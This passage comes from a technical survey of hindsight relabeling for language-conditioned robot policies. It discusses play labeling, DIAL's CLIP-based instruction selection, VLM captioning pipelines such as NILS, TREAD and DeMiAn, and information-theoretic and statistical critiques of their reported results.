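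They also corrupted a perfect teacher's labels by swapping each of the four attributes with a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, only about 6% of labels are entirely correct (0.5⁴), yet the agent did 80% as well as with clean labels. I would not expect a cloned policy to tolerate this much noise, if only because it would lack the correct rewards this agent kept receiving for its original instructions. The grid also made the errors less harmful, since fewer than two attributes were enough, on average, to identify an object.

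### Labeling play by hand

In 2020, a person was the obvious choice to write free-form English labels. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used human hindsight labels for behavior cloning on a simulated robot arm. They recorded "play", in which a person steers the arm around a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons, trying whatever the scene allows. Nobody assigns tasks, so the recordings start with no labels.

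A program cut about seven hours of play into roughly 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds. Each window's last frame automatically became its goal image, as in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. To add language, Lynch and Sermanet drew windows at random and showed each one to a person, along with its first and last frames. The person typed an answer to the question "How do I go from start to finish?", and the answer became the window's instruction. This produced 10,000 pairs of windows and instructions.

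The ten thousand labeled clips are 0.1% of the windows, and according to the abstract, less than 1% of the data needs language labels. These percentages understate the labeling work. At one to two seconds each, the clips add up to between 2.8 and 5.6 hours of video, and the whole recording lasts seven hours. A tiny share of the windows can cover a large part of the footage because the windows overlap heavily.

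Lynch and Sermanet asked annotators to describe only the main actions, in words that would get another person to produce a similar video. "Open the drawer" was a good label, while an account of how the hand approached the handle was too detailed. Random windows still led to labels such as "do nothing" and "slightly close your hand", which may be accurate but are not commands people are likely to give.

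A single policy then trained on both kinds of goal, with one encoder for goal images and another for sentences, both mapping to the same representation. The policy could therefore learn how to move from the millions of unlabeled windows and use the labeled ones to connect language to those movements.

| Training data | Goal at test time | Success on 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 demonstrations of the test tasks, with hindsight labels | sentence | 20.0% |
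| About 1.5 hours of play, partly labeled | sentence | 47.1% |
| About 7 hours of play, unlabeled | image | 66.4% |
| About 7 hours of play, partly labeled | sentence | 68.6% |

The demonstrations also last about 1.5 hours, so the first two rows compare equal amounts of data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the movements differ and the play-trained policy also learned from goal images. But all 18 tasks take place at the same desk, so a policy that ignored its instruction could hardly have come close to 68.6%, even though the state of the desk gives some hints (an open drawer rules out "open the drawer").

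### Letting annotators choose the clip

A random window can start halfway through one action and end halfway through the next, or contain nothing worth describing. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) therefore let the annotators choose the clips. They watched a recording of about ten minutes, marked the start and end of 24 behaviors, and wrote a command for each.

| Source of the text | Directed at an object or location | Several actions in one instruction |
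|---|---|---|
| Labels for random windows | 47% | 16% |
| Labels for clips the annotators chose | 83% | under 1% |
| Commands that people gave the robot | 84% | under 1% |

The new labels resembled real commands much more closely. They were probably also more informative, since a label with no object or location, such as "move your hand", fits many movements. But Lynch and colleagues compared only the text of the labels, not policies trained on each kind.

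Ten operators spent 2,700 hours using physical robots to push eight plastic blocks around a board, and 64 annotators produced 299,000 labeled clips with 87,000 different instructions. When training began, the labeled clips amounted to only 18% of the recorded time. Annotation was the bottleneck, and DIAL and later methods use vision-language models for that step.

Lynch and colleagues estimate that the policy succeeds 93.5% of the time across the 87,000 instructions, based on ten trials of each of 20 randomly chosen instructions. The 87,000 instructions are distinct strings, but many presumably describe the same push in different words, so they are not 87,000 separate skills.

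The evidence that the policy follows its instructions is still fairly good. The same eight blocks are on the board in every recording, so the scene rarely reveals which one to push. A person could also guide the robot through arrangements such as a smiley face in 85% of trials, using an average of 15 short commands. Success fell to 25% when the person had to choose all the commands in advance, which suggests that the robot was responding to corrections made along the way.

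Both systems predate VLAs, and their policies are now mostly of historical interest. The labeling question they raised still matters because the value of a hindsight label depends on what else the robot did in the same scene.

### Three cans in a row

Suppose three cans stand in a row, and an operator has picked up the left, middle and right can equally often from the same opening view. Every recording has the label "pick up a can". The image leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the action. The label is always the same, so it removes none of this, and I(a; l | o) is 0. The best a policy can do is give each can a probability of 1/3. (A policy trained to minimize squared error, as in *Interactive Language*, would do something odder. It would learn the average of the three motions, which leads to the middle can whatever the user wants.)

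Now an annotator watches the recordings and relabels them "pick up the left can", "pick up the middle can" and "pick up the right can". Each label specifies which can the robot takes, so I(a; l | o) rises to 1.58 bits without any new actions.

If the operator picked up the left can every time, adding detail to the label would not help, as with the mug-only recordings. I(a; l | o) would still be 0 even if the annotator added the can's color, brand and distance from the table edge.

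| Cans picked up | Labels | Uncertainty about the action, scene known | The same, with the label also known | I(a; l \| o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each equally often | "a can" | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Each equally often | "an end can" or "the middle can" | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Each equally often | "left", "middle" or "right" | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Left 90%, the others 5% each | "left", "middle" or "right" | 0.57 bits | 0 bits | 0.57 bits |
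| Always left | any true description | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The general rule follows from subtracting the information in the old labels from the information in the new ones. Relabeling leaves the images and actions alone, so H(a | o) is the same in both cases and cancels:

I(a; l_new | o) − I(a; l_old | o) = H(a | o, l_old) − H(a | o, l_new)

Since entropy is never negative, the gain can be at most H(a | o, l_old), the uncertainty about the action that remained under the old labels. Hindsight relabeling cannot add variation in behavior, so it helps only if the robot did different things in the same scene and the new labels distinguish behaviors that the old ones did not.

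Some of that remaining uncertainty isn't worth resolving, such as the part that comes from the operator's unsteady hand, which no sensible command would mention.

The rule is useful only if "the same scene" covers all views whose differences don't help predict the robot's choice. No two camera images are exactly alike, so under a strict reading every image in a dataset has only one recorded action, and there is no variation to recover. A network may also carry over what it learns between scenes. If other recordings show the robot taking the right-hand object, the policy might manage the right can here too, although nobody recorded that. The rule doesn't exclude this, but the left-only recordings provide no training signal for it.

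Results from trained policies broadly agree with the rule. Grant and colleagues gave VLAs empty or wrong prompts on LIBERO and on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. Every model they tested on both was at least twice as successful on tasks that were obvious from the scene as on visually ambiguous ones. Fang and colleagues' three-cup experiment is close to a real version of the cans example. The middle cup was taken in 20 of its 22 demonstrations, so even perfect labels could provide only about 0.53 bits of information.

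This makes play data unusually well suited to hindsight labeling. Over several hours at one desk, an operator opens the drawer, moves the block and presses each button from much the same view, and no existing labels account for the differences between these behaviors. Datasets in which operators repeated one task per scene contain far less of this variation, and describing them carefully afterward doesn't add it.

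## DIAL: choosing new instructions with a fine-tuned vision-language model

Recordings of assigned tasks, like recordings of play, can vary more than their labels do. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues had 80,000 recordings of a mobile robot handling drinks, snacks and drawers in an office kitchen. Before each recording, the operator received one of 551 fixed commands, such as "pick coke can", and that command became the label. The commands did not use relative positions, so if three Coke cans stood on the counter, the operator decided which one to take and the label did not record the choice.

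Only 2,800 of the recordings, or 3.5%, also had human descriptions. For each of these, two people each looked at the first and last frames and wrote how someone might command a robot to get from one to the other. DIAL (Data-driven Instruction Augmentation for Language-conditioned control) trains a vision-language model on these 5,600 descriptions, uses it to choose new labels for all 80,000 recordings, and then trains a policy on both the old and new labels.

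### Training CLIP to match recordings with descriptions

The vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and text from the internet. It has an image network and a text network, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of an image and its caption close together.

A recording is not a single image, so Xiao and colleagues run the image network on the first frame and the last frame, join the two results and pass them through a small extra network. Call the resulting embedding of recording n vₙ, and the embedding of its human description tₙ. Both have length 1, so their dot product tₙ·vₙ is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. Fine-tuning uses batches of 64 recordings with their descriptions and minimizes this contrastive loss:

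L = −Σₙ [ log( exp(tₙ·vₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(tₖ·vₙ/α) ) + log( exp(tₙ·vₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(tₙ·vₖ/α) ) ]

All the sums run over the batch. The left fraction is the probability that the model picks the correct description out of the 64 for recording n, and the right fraction is the probability that it picks the correct recording for description n. Random guessing would make both 1/64. The temperature α controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

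This loss favors details that distinguish recordings from one another. If a batch contains one recording of the left can and another of the right can, the model can match both correctly only if its embeddings reflect position. For each recording, the loss also treats every other description in the batch as wrong, even if it is true, so the score only approximates whether a sentence is true of a recording.

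Accurate labeling required both the internet training and the fine-tuning. Labels were much less accurate when Xiao and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning, or trained the same network from scratch on robot data alone.

### Scoring 18,719 candidate instructions

DIAL does not write new labels. It chooses them from a fixed list of 18,719 sentences, about half of them human descriptions and half from the language model GPT-3. (The breakdown in the paper, 9,393 human sentences and 9,336 from GPT-3, can't be quite right. It adds up to 18,729, and people had written only 5,600 descriptions.)

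GPT-3 produced its half by varying the 551 commands, with a prompt that encouraged it to invent details. For example, "pick up the orange" might become "raise the orange next to the vase", whether or not there was a vase. Xiao and colleagues relied on CLIP to filter out invented details that did not fit. CLIP selected only 3,675 different sentences, and 86.3% of its selections were human-written.

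For each recording, DIAL computes the cosine similarity between the recording and every candidate. It then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(l) = exp(sim(l)/α) / Σ exp(sim(l′)/α)

The sum runs over all the candidates l′. DIAL has two rules for deciding which candidates become labels:

- **Top-k selection** keeps the k candidates with the highest similarity, so every recording gets exactly k new labels.
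- **Min-p selection** keeps every candidate whose probability is at least p. A recording can get at most 1/p labels, because the probabilities add up to 1, and it may get none.

Suppose a robot has taken the left can from a row of three, the list has only five candidates, and α is 0.02. The similarities below are invented. Subtracting the highest one, 0.80, from each simplifies the arithmetic without changing the probabilities.

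| Candidate | Similarity | exp((similarity − 0.80)/0.02) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the left can" | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| "lift the can on the left of the table" | 0.79 | 0.607 | 0.295 |
| "pick up a can" | 0.78 | 0.368 | 0.179 |
| "pick up the middle can" | 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With p = 0.2, min-p selection keeps the two sentences that name the left can. With p = 0.1, it also keeps "pick up a can", which is true but does not specify which can. With p = 0.3, it keeps only the top sentence. Top-k selection with k = 4 would include the false label about the middle can.

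The probability measures how a candidate's similarity compares with the others', not how likely the candidate is to be true. Adding a sixth candidate, "grab the leftmost can", with a similarity of 0.80 lowers the probability of "lift the can on the left of the table" from 0.295 to 0.198. Min-p selection at 0.2 then rejects that instruction, although it is as true as before. If all five original candidates were false, and one had a similarity of 0.40 and the others 0.30, that one would get a probability of 0.97 and become a label.

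The real probabilities are lower because they are split among so many sentences. For a recording made under the command "place green can in white bowl", the top candidate included the correct detail that the bowl was on the left side of the table, and had a probability of 0.22. The third candidate included the false detail that the can was placed close to a water bottle, and had a probability of 0.12. Min-p selection at 0.2 keeps only the top candidate, whereas top-k selection with k = 3 also keeps the false one.

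Xiao and colleagues used p = 0.2 for their main results. This produced 38,516 new labels for 80,000 recordings, so more than half of the recordings received none. According to human judges, about 69% of the new labels were true.

### Training the policy

The last stage is ordinary behavior cloning. The policy uses the architecture of RT-1, an earlier Google robot policy. It trains on three sets of labels: the original commands, the human descriptions and the labels DIAL selected. All three sets draw on the same 80,000 recordings.

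This makes the comparison fairly clean. A policy trained on only the commands and human descriptions uses the same recordings as one that also gets DIAL's labels. Both process the instruction with the fine-tuned CLIP's text network, so a better text encoder can't explain a difference between them. However, the extra labels change how often each recording appears in training.

### Success on 60 new instructions

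Xiao and colleagues tested the policies on a real robot with 60 instructions that did not appear word for word in any of the training sets. They classified 34 as spatial ("pick the left coke can"), 16 as rephrased versions of the original commands ("lift the orange soda") and 10 as semantic, meaning tasks that the original commands did not cover ("move the lonely object to the others").

| Labels used in training | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
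|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 30.0% | 40.0% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| Commands | 38.0% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 33.8% |
| Commands and human descriptions | 46.0% | 60.0% | 15.4% | 42.5% |
| Human descriptions and DIAL | 58.0% | 46.7% | 15.4% | 47.5% |
| Commands and DIAL | 50.0% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| All three | 68.0% | 66.7% | 30.8% | 60.0% |

Adding DIAL's labels to the other two sets raised success from 42.5% to 60.0%. The paper's reported improvement of over 40% is relative (60.0 / 42.5 ≈ 1.41), and the absolute gain is 17.5 percentage points.

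With 80 trials per policy, those rates correspond to 34 and 48 successes. The standard error of the difference, which estimates how much it would typically vary if the same two policies ran another 80 trials each, is

√(0.425 × 0.575 / 80 + 0.600 × 0.400 / 80) ≈ 0.078

The observed difference is therefore about 2.2 standard errors (0.175 / 0.078). Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in 40. That is decent evidence for a robot experiment, but the calculation somewhat overstates its strength. It treats all 80 trials as independent although there were only 60 instructions, and it leaves out variation between training runs. The 60.0% is also the best result from six DIAL settings, and the others reached between 35.0% and 56.3%. I expect a repeat of the experiment would find a smaller gain.

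Most of the gain came from spatial instructions, where success rose from 46% to 68%. These percentages are consistent with 23 and 34 successes in 50 trials, so they account for 11 of the 14 additional successes. Rephrased instructions account for one and semantic instructions for two.

DIAL's labels did little without the human descriptions. Adding DIAL's labels to the commands alone raised success from 33.8% to 36.7%, which is well within the noise. (This policy probably got one trial per instruction, since 36.7% fits 22 successes in 60 trials but isn't possible with 80.) The human labels, which are presumably more accurate, may help the policy learn what the new words mean despite DIAL's errors. But the gain of 2.9 points without human descriptions and the gain of 17.5 points with them differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish that DIAL, which needs human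 labels to fine-tune CLIP, also needs them in the policy's training data.

Adding DIAL's labels to the human descriptions raised the success rate from 27.5% to 47.5%, but much of that improvement could come from the additional motions in the training data. The policy with only human descriptions trained on 2,800 recordings, while DIAL's labels let the other policy train on tens of thousands more.

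### Labels written without looking at the scene

Xiao and colleagues tested whether more varied language would help by itself, without CLIP's check against the images. They trained three policies on the commands and human descriptions plus extra instructions, altered in one of three other ways for each policy. All three did worse than the policy trained without the extra instructions.

| Added labels | Spatial | Overall |
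|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| Random noise in the instruction's embedding | 36.0% | 33.8% |
| Instructions proposed by GPT-3 | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for single words | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| DIAL | 68.0% | 60.0% |

Only the synonym policy is at least two standard errors below 42.5%, so the ranking of the three means little. But none of them shows any sign of the benefit that DIAL's labels brought.

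The synonyms came from a hand-written list and were applied without regard to the scene. The list allowed "half dome" or "chalice" for "bowl", "clear" for "bottle" and "correctly" for "upright". It also turned "chip" into "snack" and "rxbar", a brand of snack bar, into "snack bar", so labels for two different objects could become nearly identical.

Xiao and colleagues are inconsistent about which prompt they used to have GPT-3 propose instructions. One passage describes a prompt meant to preserve the meaning, and another points to the prompt that encouraged invented details. If they used the second prompt, a recording of the robot picking up the left can could have been labeled "pick up the right can".

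Such labels do damage even when they are right as often as random guesses. Suppose a tenth of all labels containing "left" are true human descriptions, and GPT-3 invented the position in the rest without seeing which of three cans the robot took. The robot then took the left can in 10% + 90%/3, or 40%, of the recordings labeled "left", compared with 33% if the word were unrelated to the can's position. The true labels alone would provide 1.58 bits of information about which can to take. In the mixture, position words provide about 0.014 bits, so a policy loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

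Training on reworded instructions does not necessarily harm a policy. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) continued training OpenVLA on its LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, but replaced the instructions for the ten tasks with 210 paraphrases. Before this training, paraphrasing an instruction lowered success by 38.0 points, from 85.6% to 47.6%. Afterward, the policy did about equally well with the original wording (81.6%) and with paraphrases (83.6%). A control trained for just as long on the original wording still lost 32.0 points when given paraphrases.

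Li and colleagues also gave the policy another task's instruction and counted how often it completed the scene's original task anyway. It did so 2.4% of the time before the training on paraphrases and 2.8% after. The policy had become tolerant of rewording but depended on its instruction as much as before. The test could hardly have shown greater dependence, since nearly all of the policy's success already depended on the instruction.

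The difference from DIAL's baselines probably comes from how consistently each sentence is paired with an action. In LIBERO, each paraphrase belongs to one task, so it is always paired with that task's motions, even if its wording is a little off. (One of the researchers judged that about a third of the test paraphrases had changed the task.) In the kitchen recordings, an invented "left" could be paired with a motion toward any of the cans.

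### Did DIAL make the policy follow its instructions?

The most direct evidence is a demonstration with three cans in a row. From the same starting scene, Xiao and colleagues asked for the right, middle and left cans in turn, and the policy trained with DIAL's labels took the correct can each time. Policies trained without those labels repeated the same motion or picked a can seemingly at random.

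This is a same-scene test with three feasible instructions, so a policy that ignored language would average at most one success in three. A policy that chose at random would get all three right once in 27 attempts on average. The policy had therefore probably learned to use position words, but the demonstration is an illustration with no trial count, so it doesn't show how reliably the policy used them.

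The spatial score is the next best evidence. The test instructions include many mirrored pairs, such as "pick the left coke can" and "pick the right coke can". A policy that always goes to the same side fails one instruction in each pair, so it can't score well on them. The rise from 46% to 68% is hard to explain unless the policy made more use of words like "left". However, the category also includes "raise the blue tin", which tests vocabulary.

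The overall score is a weaker measure of grounding because it also depends on vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues removed test sentences that matched a training label, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. A remaining sentence could still differ from a training label by one word, and DIAL's labels contain far more everyday phrasing than the fixed commands. A policy trained on DIAL's labels may therefore succeed more often just because the test wording is more familiar.

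That effect can be large. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested a version of π0 already trained on rephrased instructions. It succeeded 69% of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", and 8% of the time without the word "purple". When wording can change the success rate this much, a score based on one or two trials per sentence depends considerably on which sentences the test includes.

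Motor skill affects the score too. None of the 551 commands given to the operators asked for wiping, so "use the sponge to clean the apple" requires a motion they were not told to perform, and new labels could not add it to the data. The failures that Xiao and colleagues show include moving a can to the right instead of toward the bottom of the table and reversing "move orange near to the chip bag". The paper does not report how often the robot went for the correct object but failed to complete the task, so readers cannot separate language understanding from motor skill in the 60.0% score.

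DIAL's labels, like any hindsight labels, could help only where the recorded behavior varied. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how often operators took different cans in similar scenes. Hindsight labels are not always enough, since a VLA that Glossop and colleagues trained on them alone navigated well but largely ignored language.

DIAL's labels are also limited because they rely on only the first and last frames of each episode. Those frames can show that a mug moved from the table to the shelf, but not whether the robot held it by the handle or the rim, which path it took, or whether it bumped into something on the way. If a robot opens a drawer and closes it again, the two frames look the same. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that neither the annotators nor CLIP could tell how the robot carried out a task, and they suggest using the full video instead.

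### What later pipelines replaced

Later labeling systems have mostly followed that suggestion and have also dropped the fixed list of sentences. *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced NILS, which uses several pretrained models, without fine-tuning on robot data, to detect the objects in a video and track how they move. A language model then writes a label from these observations. In a test on 14 long recordings, with the boundaries between tasks given, human judges accepted 84% of NILS's labels, 51% of GPT-4o's, and 5% of those from X-CLIP, a video model that chooses among candidate sentences much as CLIP does. X-CLIP's low score fits the poor results DIAL's developers got from CLIP before fine-tuning.

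As general vision-language models improved, a single model could do most of this work. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) use Gemini 2.5 Pro to write labels for the parts of a video. They say their method differs from DIAL mainly in that DIAL uses predetermined labels and needs fine-tuning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, give their model up to ten frames per segment and ask for several kinds of description.

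Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) still fine-tuned the labeling model in *FineVLA*, because they found that general models often miss details such as the grasp and the direction of approach. They trained it on 47,159 recordings with descriptions that people had checked, so that it could label future recordings. As in DIAL, people help label some recordings and the fine-tuned model labels others, but *FineVLA* does this on a larger scale, and its model writes the descriptions instead of choosing from existing ones.

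Free-form captions can describe things that no fixed list contains, but they lose a useful feature of min-p selection, which can leave a recording without a new label and did so for more than half of DIAL's recordings. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues warn that a vision-language model asked to describe a robot's attempt will usually produce some instruction, even if the robot only moved by accident.

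## Writing detailed labels with captioning models

DIAL labels a recording as a whole. If a robot puts a mug on a plate and then moves a box of pudding, every frame gets the same sentence. Later pipelines use large VLMs to split a recording into steps and describe each one, often with details such as which arm moved or where the gripper touched the object. This produces many more labels but doesn't add any new robot behavior to the dataset.

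### Finding the steps in a recording

In 2024, general VLMs could often name the object a robot had handled but got the order of events wrong. NILS, the system from *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, therefore leaves the tracking to specialized models:

1. Gemini lists the objects in eight frames spread over the video, and the system merges different names for the same object.
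2. Detection, depth and tracking models follow each object's position, its state (an open drawer, for instance) and its distance from the gripper.
3. A set of rules marks likely boundaries between steps, such as the moment a drawer closes or the gripper opens. A language model then reads short notes on what changed between two boundaries and writes an instruction.

NILS scores each possible boundary and drops those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer but more reliable labels. Plain captioning offers no such control.

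Finding the boundaries is a large part of the difficulty. NILS's 84% accuracy was for recordings with the boundaries given. When NILS had to find them itself, judges accepted 66% of its labels, or 47% without the depth estimates.

NILS labeled 31,000 trajectories from BridgeData V2 for about $200, compared with an estimated $5,000 for crowdsourced labels. The researchers then trained Octo, an open-source robot policy, on each set of labels. On a real robot, with two tasks and 15 trials of each, the policy trained on NILS labels succeeded 19 times and the one trained on human labels 18 times. In simulation both nearly always failed, but the policy trained on human labels got the grounding right in 41.7% of trials, compared with 29.6% for the one trained on NILS labels. Machine labels may therefore be a workable substitute for human ones. The experiment doesn't show that more detailed labels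 improve grounding, because it didn't compare them with vaguer ones.

Two other systems from 2024 changed how much behavior each label covers. SPRINT combines short skills into longer sequences, which Kuramshin and colleagues describe as the opposite of splitting long demonstrations. STEER uses dense language labels for low-level instructions, and Hu and colleagues consider it one of the forerunners of their own, more detailed descriptions.

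### One demonstration, eight labels

By 2026, a single VLM could do the whole job. Kuramshin and colleagues' system, TREAD, queries Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. In one example, a simulated LIBERO demonstration, the robot puts a white mug on a plate and then a chocolate pudding to the left of the plate.

- **Plan.** Gemini receives the original instruction and the first image, and lists the steps it expects. The image matters because putting a bowl in a drawer takes an extra step if the drawer is closed.
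- **Segment.** Gemini receives the video and the plan, and gives a start and end time for each step. Asking it to segment the video without a plan worked poorly.
- **Rephrase.** Gemini looks at the first image of each clip and writes alternative instructions that mention visible properties or positions, such as "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop".

The first two queries turn the demonstration into eight clips, four for each object. Each label joins a motion to an object and, for the last two motions, a destination:

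| Motion | Clips 1 to 4 | Clips 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | the white mug | the small rectangular object |
| Lift | the white mug | the small rectangular object |
| Move | the white mug, to the plate | the small rectangular object, to the left of the plate |
| Place | the white mug, on the plate | the small rectangular object, on the table |

The new labels are more specific about timing but less specific about the object. The original instruction named the chocolate pudding, whereas "small rectangular object" could fit other packages. The last label also omits the position beside the plate.

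Gemini's prompt also includes worked examples to show it the format. In one of them, the task is to put a mug on the left plate, but the steps move the mug to the right plate.

### What step labels add, and where

Step labels can add information that the image lacks partway through a recording. Suppose a robot opens a drawer and closes it again, and the policy sees one image at a time. When the drawer is half open and the gripper is on the handle, the robot is pulling in some frames and pushing in others. If the two kinds of frame look alike and are equally common, the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the direction. The labels "pull the drawer open" and "push the drawer closed" remove that uncertainty, while the label "open the drawer and close it again" doesn't reduce it because it applies to both kinds of frame.

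This does increase I(a; l | o), but the added information is mostly about how far the task has progressed, which a policy with access to earlier frames could infer from them.

Step labels add no alternative task at the start of the scene. If every demonstration from the mug scene's opening view begins with the mug, the only step label paired with that view is "Grasp the white mug" or a paraphrase. The instruction still provides 0 bits there, as in the mug-only recordings.

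Splitting might still help indirectly. Clip 5 begins with the mug on the plate, in a view that otherwise resembles the opening one, and its instruction is to fetch the pudding. A network could learn from this clip to fetch the pudding on request, and then do so from the opening view as well. But the training data also fits a network that takes the pudding whenever the mug is already on the plate, without using the instruction.

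### TREAD on new combinations of scene and instruction

Kuramshin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with seven new combinations of a familiar scene and a familiar instruction. One task was to open the top drawer in a kitchen where the robot had trained only on other tasks. They fine-tuned Octo and π0-FAST (a VLA built on a pretrained VLM) on LIBERO demonstrations with and without TREAD's labels, and ran 30 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors where available.

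| Policy and labels | One-goal tasks | Two-goal tasks: at least one goal | Two-goal tasks: both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, original | 7 ± 4 | 13 ± 4 | 0 |
| Octo, with steps | 27 ± 10 | 50 ± 10 | 0 |
| Octo, with rephrased steps | about 22 | about 43 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, original | 28 ± 18 | 73 ± 3 | 7 ± 3 |
| π0-FAST, with steps | 31 ± 20 | 82 ± 11 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, with rephrased steps | 34 ± 16 | 82 ± 9 | 0 |

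The error bars are wide because success rates varied greatly between tasks. Thirty trials of a single task would give a standard error of at most 9 points, so chance variation between trials can't explain errors of 16 to 20. π0-FAST's gain of 6 points on one-goal tasks is therefore uninformative. Octo's gain of 20 points from step labels is about 1.9 standard errors, and its gain of 37 points in reaching at least one of two goals is about 3.4, though both come from only a few tasks.

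No policy trained with TREAD's labels completed both goals, not even π0-FAST, which had done so a few times before. This may be because many training clips now end after a single step, leaving fewer examples of continuing to the next goal.

Octo's rise from 7% to more than 20% on the one-goal tests is modest evidence that it made more use of the instruction, since a policy that repeated the scene's familiar task would normally fail them. The scores for reaching one of two goals are harder to interpret, because a policy can score by repeating the familiar task if that task shares a goal with the new one. Kuramshin and colleagues attribute the larger gains in these scores to greater overlap between the training clips and the test tasks.

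They also reworded 14 training tasks. With rephrased step labels, success on one-goal tasks rose from 47% ± 20 to 67% ± 14 for π0-FAST and from 82% ± 2 to 91% ± 6 for Octo. (The paper's text swaps the two policies' gains.) Rephrasing may not explain these gains, since π0-FAST reached 77% ± 7 with step labels alone. This test measures tolerance of rewording rather than grounding.

### DeMiAn's four kinds of caption

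TREAD produces one kind of description, an instruction for each step. Kim and colleagues asked whether other kinds would be more useful. Their system, DeMiAn, uses a VLM to write four captions for each segment of a recording:

- **Physical motion** describes how the arm and the objects move.
- **Scene composition** describes the room, the fixtures and the visible objects.
- **Arm pose** describes the arm's posture and the state of the gripper.
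- **Reasoning** describes the purpose of the segment and how it relates to the steps before and after it.

A caption costs about a tenth of a cent. The policy, based on π0.5, receives it together with the short task label.

When a test begins, the robot has not moved yet, so there is no motion to caption. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small VLM, the instructor, to write a caption from the task label and the first camera images. To choose its training examples, they measured how well the policy performed on each task with each kind of caption, then sampled the more successful kinds more often. For tasks where no caption worked better than the task label alone, the instructor learned to write nothing. The robot starts with the task label and receives the caption about two seconds later.

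On 17 tasks from RoboCasa365, a newer version of the RoboCasa benchmark, the instructor raised success from 44% to 49%. Kim and colleagues give no error bars, but with 1,700 trials per policy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so chance variation between trials would not normally produce a gain this large. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

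No kind of caption was best on every task. Motion captions raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%, and at setting a mug under a coffee machine from 29% to 60%. On MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark, reasoning captions did best at placing one object next to another (33%, compared with 25% for the plain label). On ordinary pick-and-place tasks there, the plain label did best, at 64%, compared with 60% for every kind of caption.

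Kim and colleagues also calculated that picking the best kind for each RoboCasa task would give 52%. This figure is probably too high because it uses the highest of five scores on each task, each based on 100 trials, which favors lucky results. Even if all five policies were equally good and their trials independent, taking the highest score would raise the average by nearly 5 points. The 37-point difference on the dishwasher task is too large to be explained this way, but much of the overall advantage may be due to chance.

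It is also unclear how much it helps to choose the kind of caption for each task. In 340 development trials per condition, one policy succeeded 50.4% of the time with the instructor's captions and 50.1% of the time when it always received a reasoning caption from the labeling pipeline. The instructor may therefore have learned to write useful text without gaining much from choosing between kinds of caption.

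Kim and colleagues measured task success in these experiments, but did not test different instructions in the same scene. The instructor receives only the task label and the initial images, so its caption can't add information about the user's request. If the label is "pick up a can" and three cans are on the table, the instructor can't determine which one the user means. Scene captions describe only what the image already shows, but they still raised success at picking up objects on MolmoSpaces by 13 points, so a caption can improve performance without specifying the task.

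Kim and colleagues offer some evidence from the policies' attention in one example, closing a toaster oven door. The policy trained on plain labels gave almost all of its attention within the prompt to a marker at the beginning, while the policy trained on motion captions spread its attention over words such as "push" and "inward". However, attention to a word doesn't establish that changing the word would change the movement.

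### Captions as something to predict

A policy can also learn from captions without receiving them as instructions. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues trained the VLM inside their policy to write captions of robot recordings. They also trained the policy to produce actions, but with ordinary instructions as input.

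*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) compared two kinds of caption. A script generated the first kind from the gripper's recorded motion over the next 16 time steps. According to a longer version of the paper, the script mentions a movement along an axis only if it exceeds 2.5 cm and a rotation only if it exceeds 20 degrees. GPT-5 wrote the second kind from video frames, the task instruction and hints from the script.

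Both kinds of caption improved language following and success on new tasks compared with training on robot actions alone. Performance on tasks from the training set did not change significantly. GPT-5's captions helped more than the scripted ones. When training had two phases, using captions in both worked no better than using them only in the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that captions help the model connect words with actions early on but provide no new information later, because they describe the same trajectories.

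The captions cannot have increased I(a; l | o) in the action data, because its instructions and actions stayed the same. The benefit must come from how the network learned. Training a VLM to describe which object the gripper approaches pushes it to keep linking words to objects, even where the action loss alone does not require it.

The real-robot test comes close to measuring grounding. Lin and colleagues set out 15 arrangements of six to eight objects and gave three instructions for each, all with different targets. A policy that ignored the instructions and chose the same object for all three could earn credit in only about one trial in three. Their best model averaged 69.4% task completion on the language tests, so it clearly used its instructions. But it was also trained on general image-and-text data, human videos and recordings from other robots, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect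 of robot captions. The separate comparisons support an effect on grounding, although the score also includes credit for grasping and placing.

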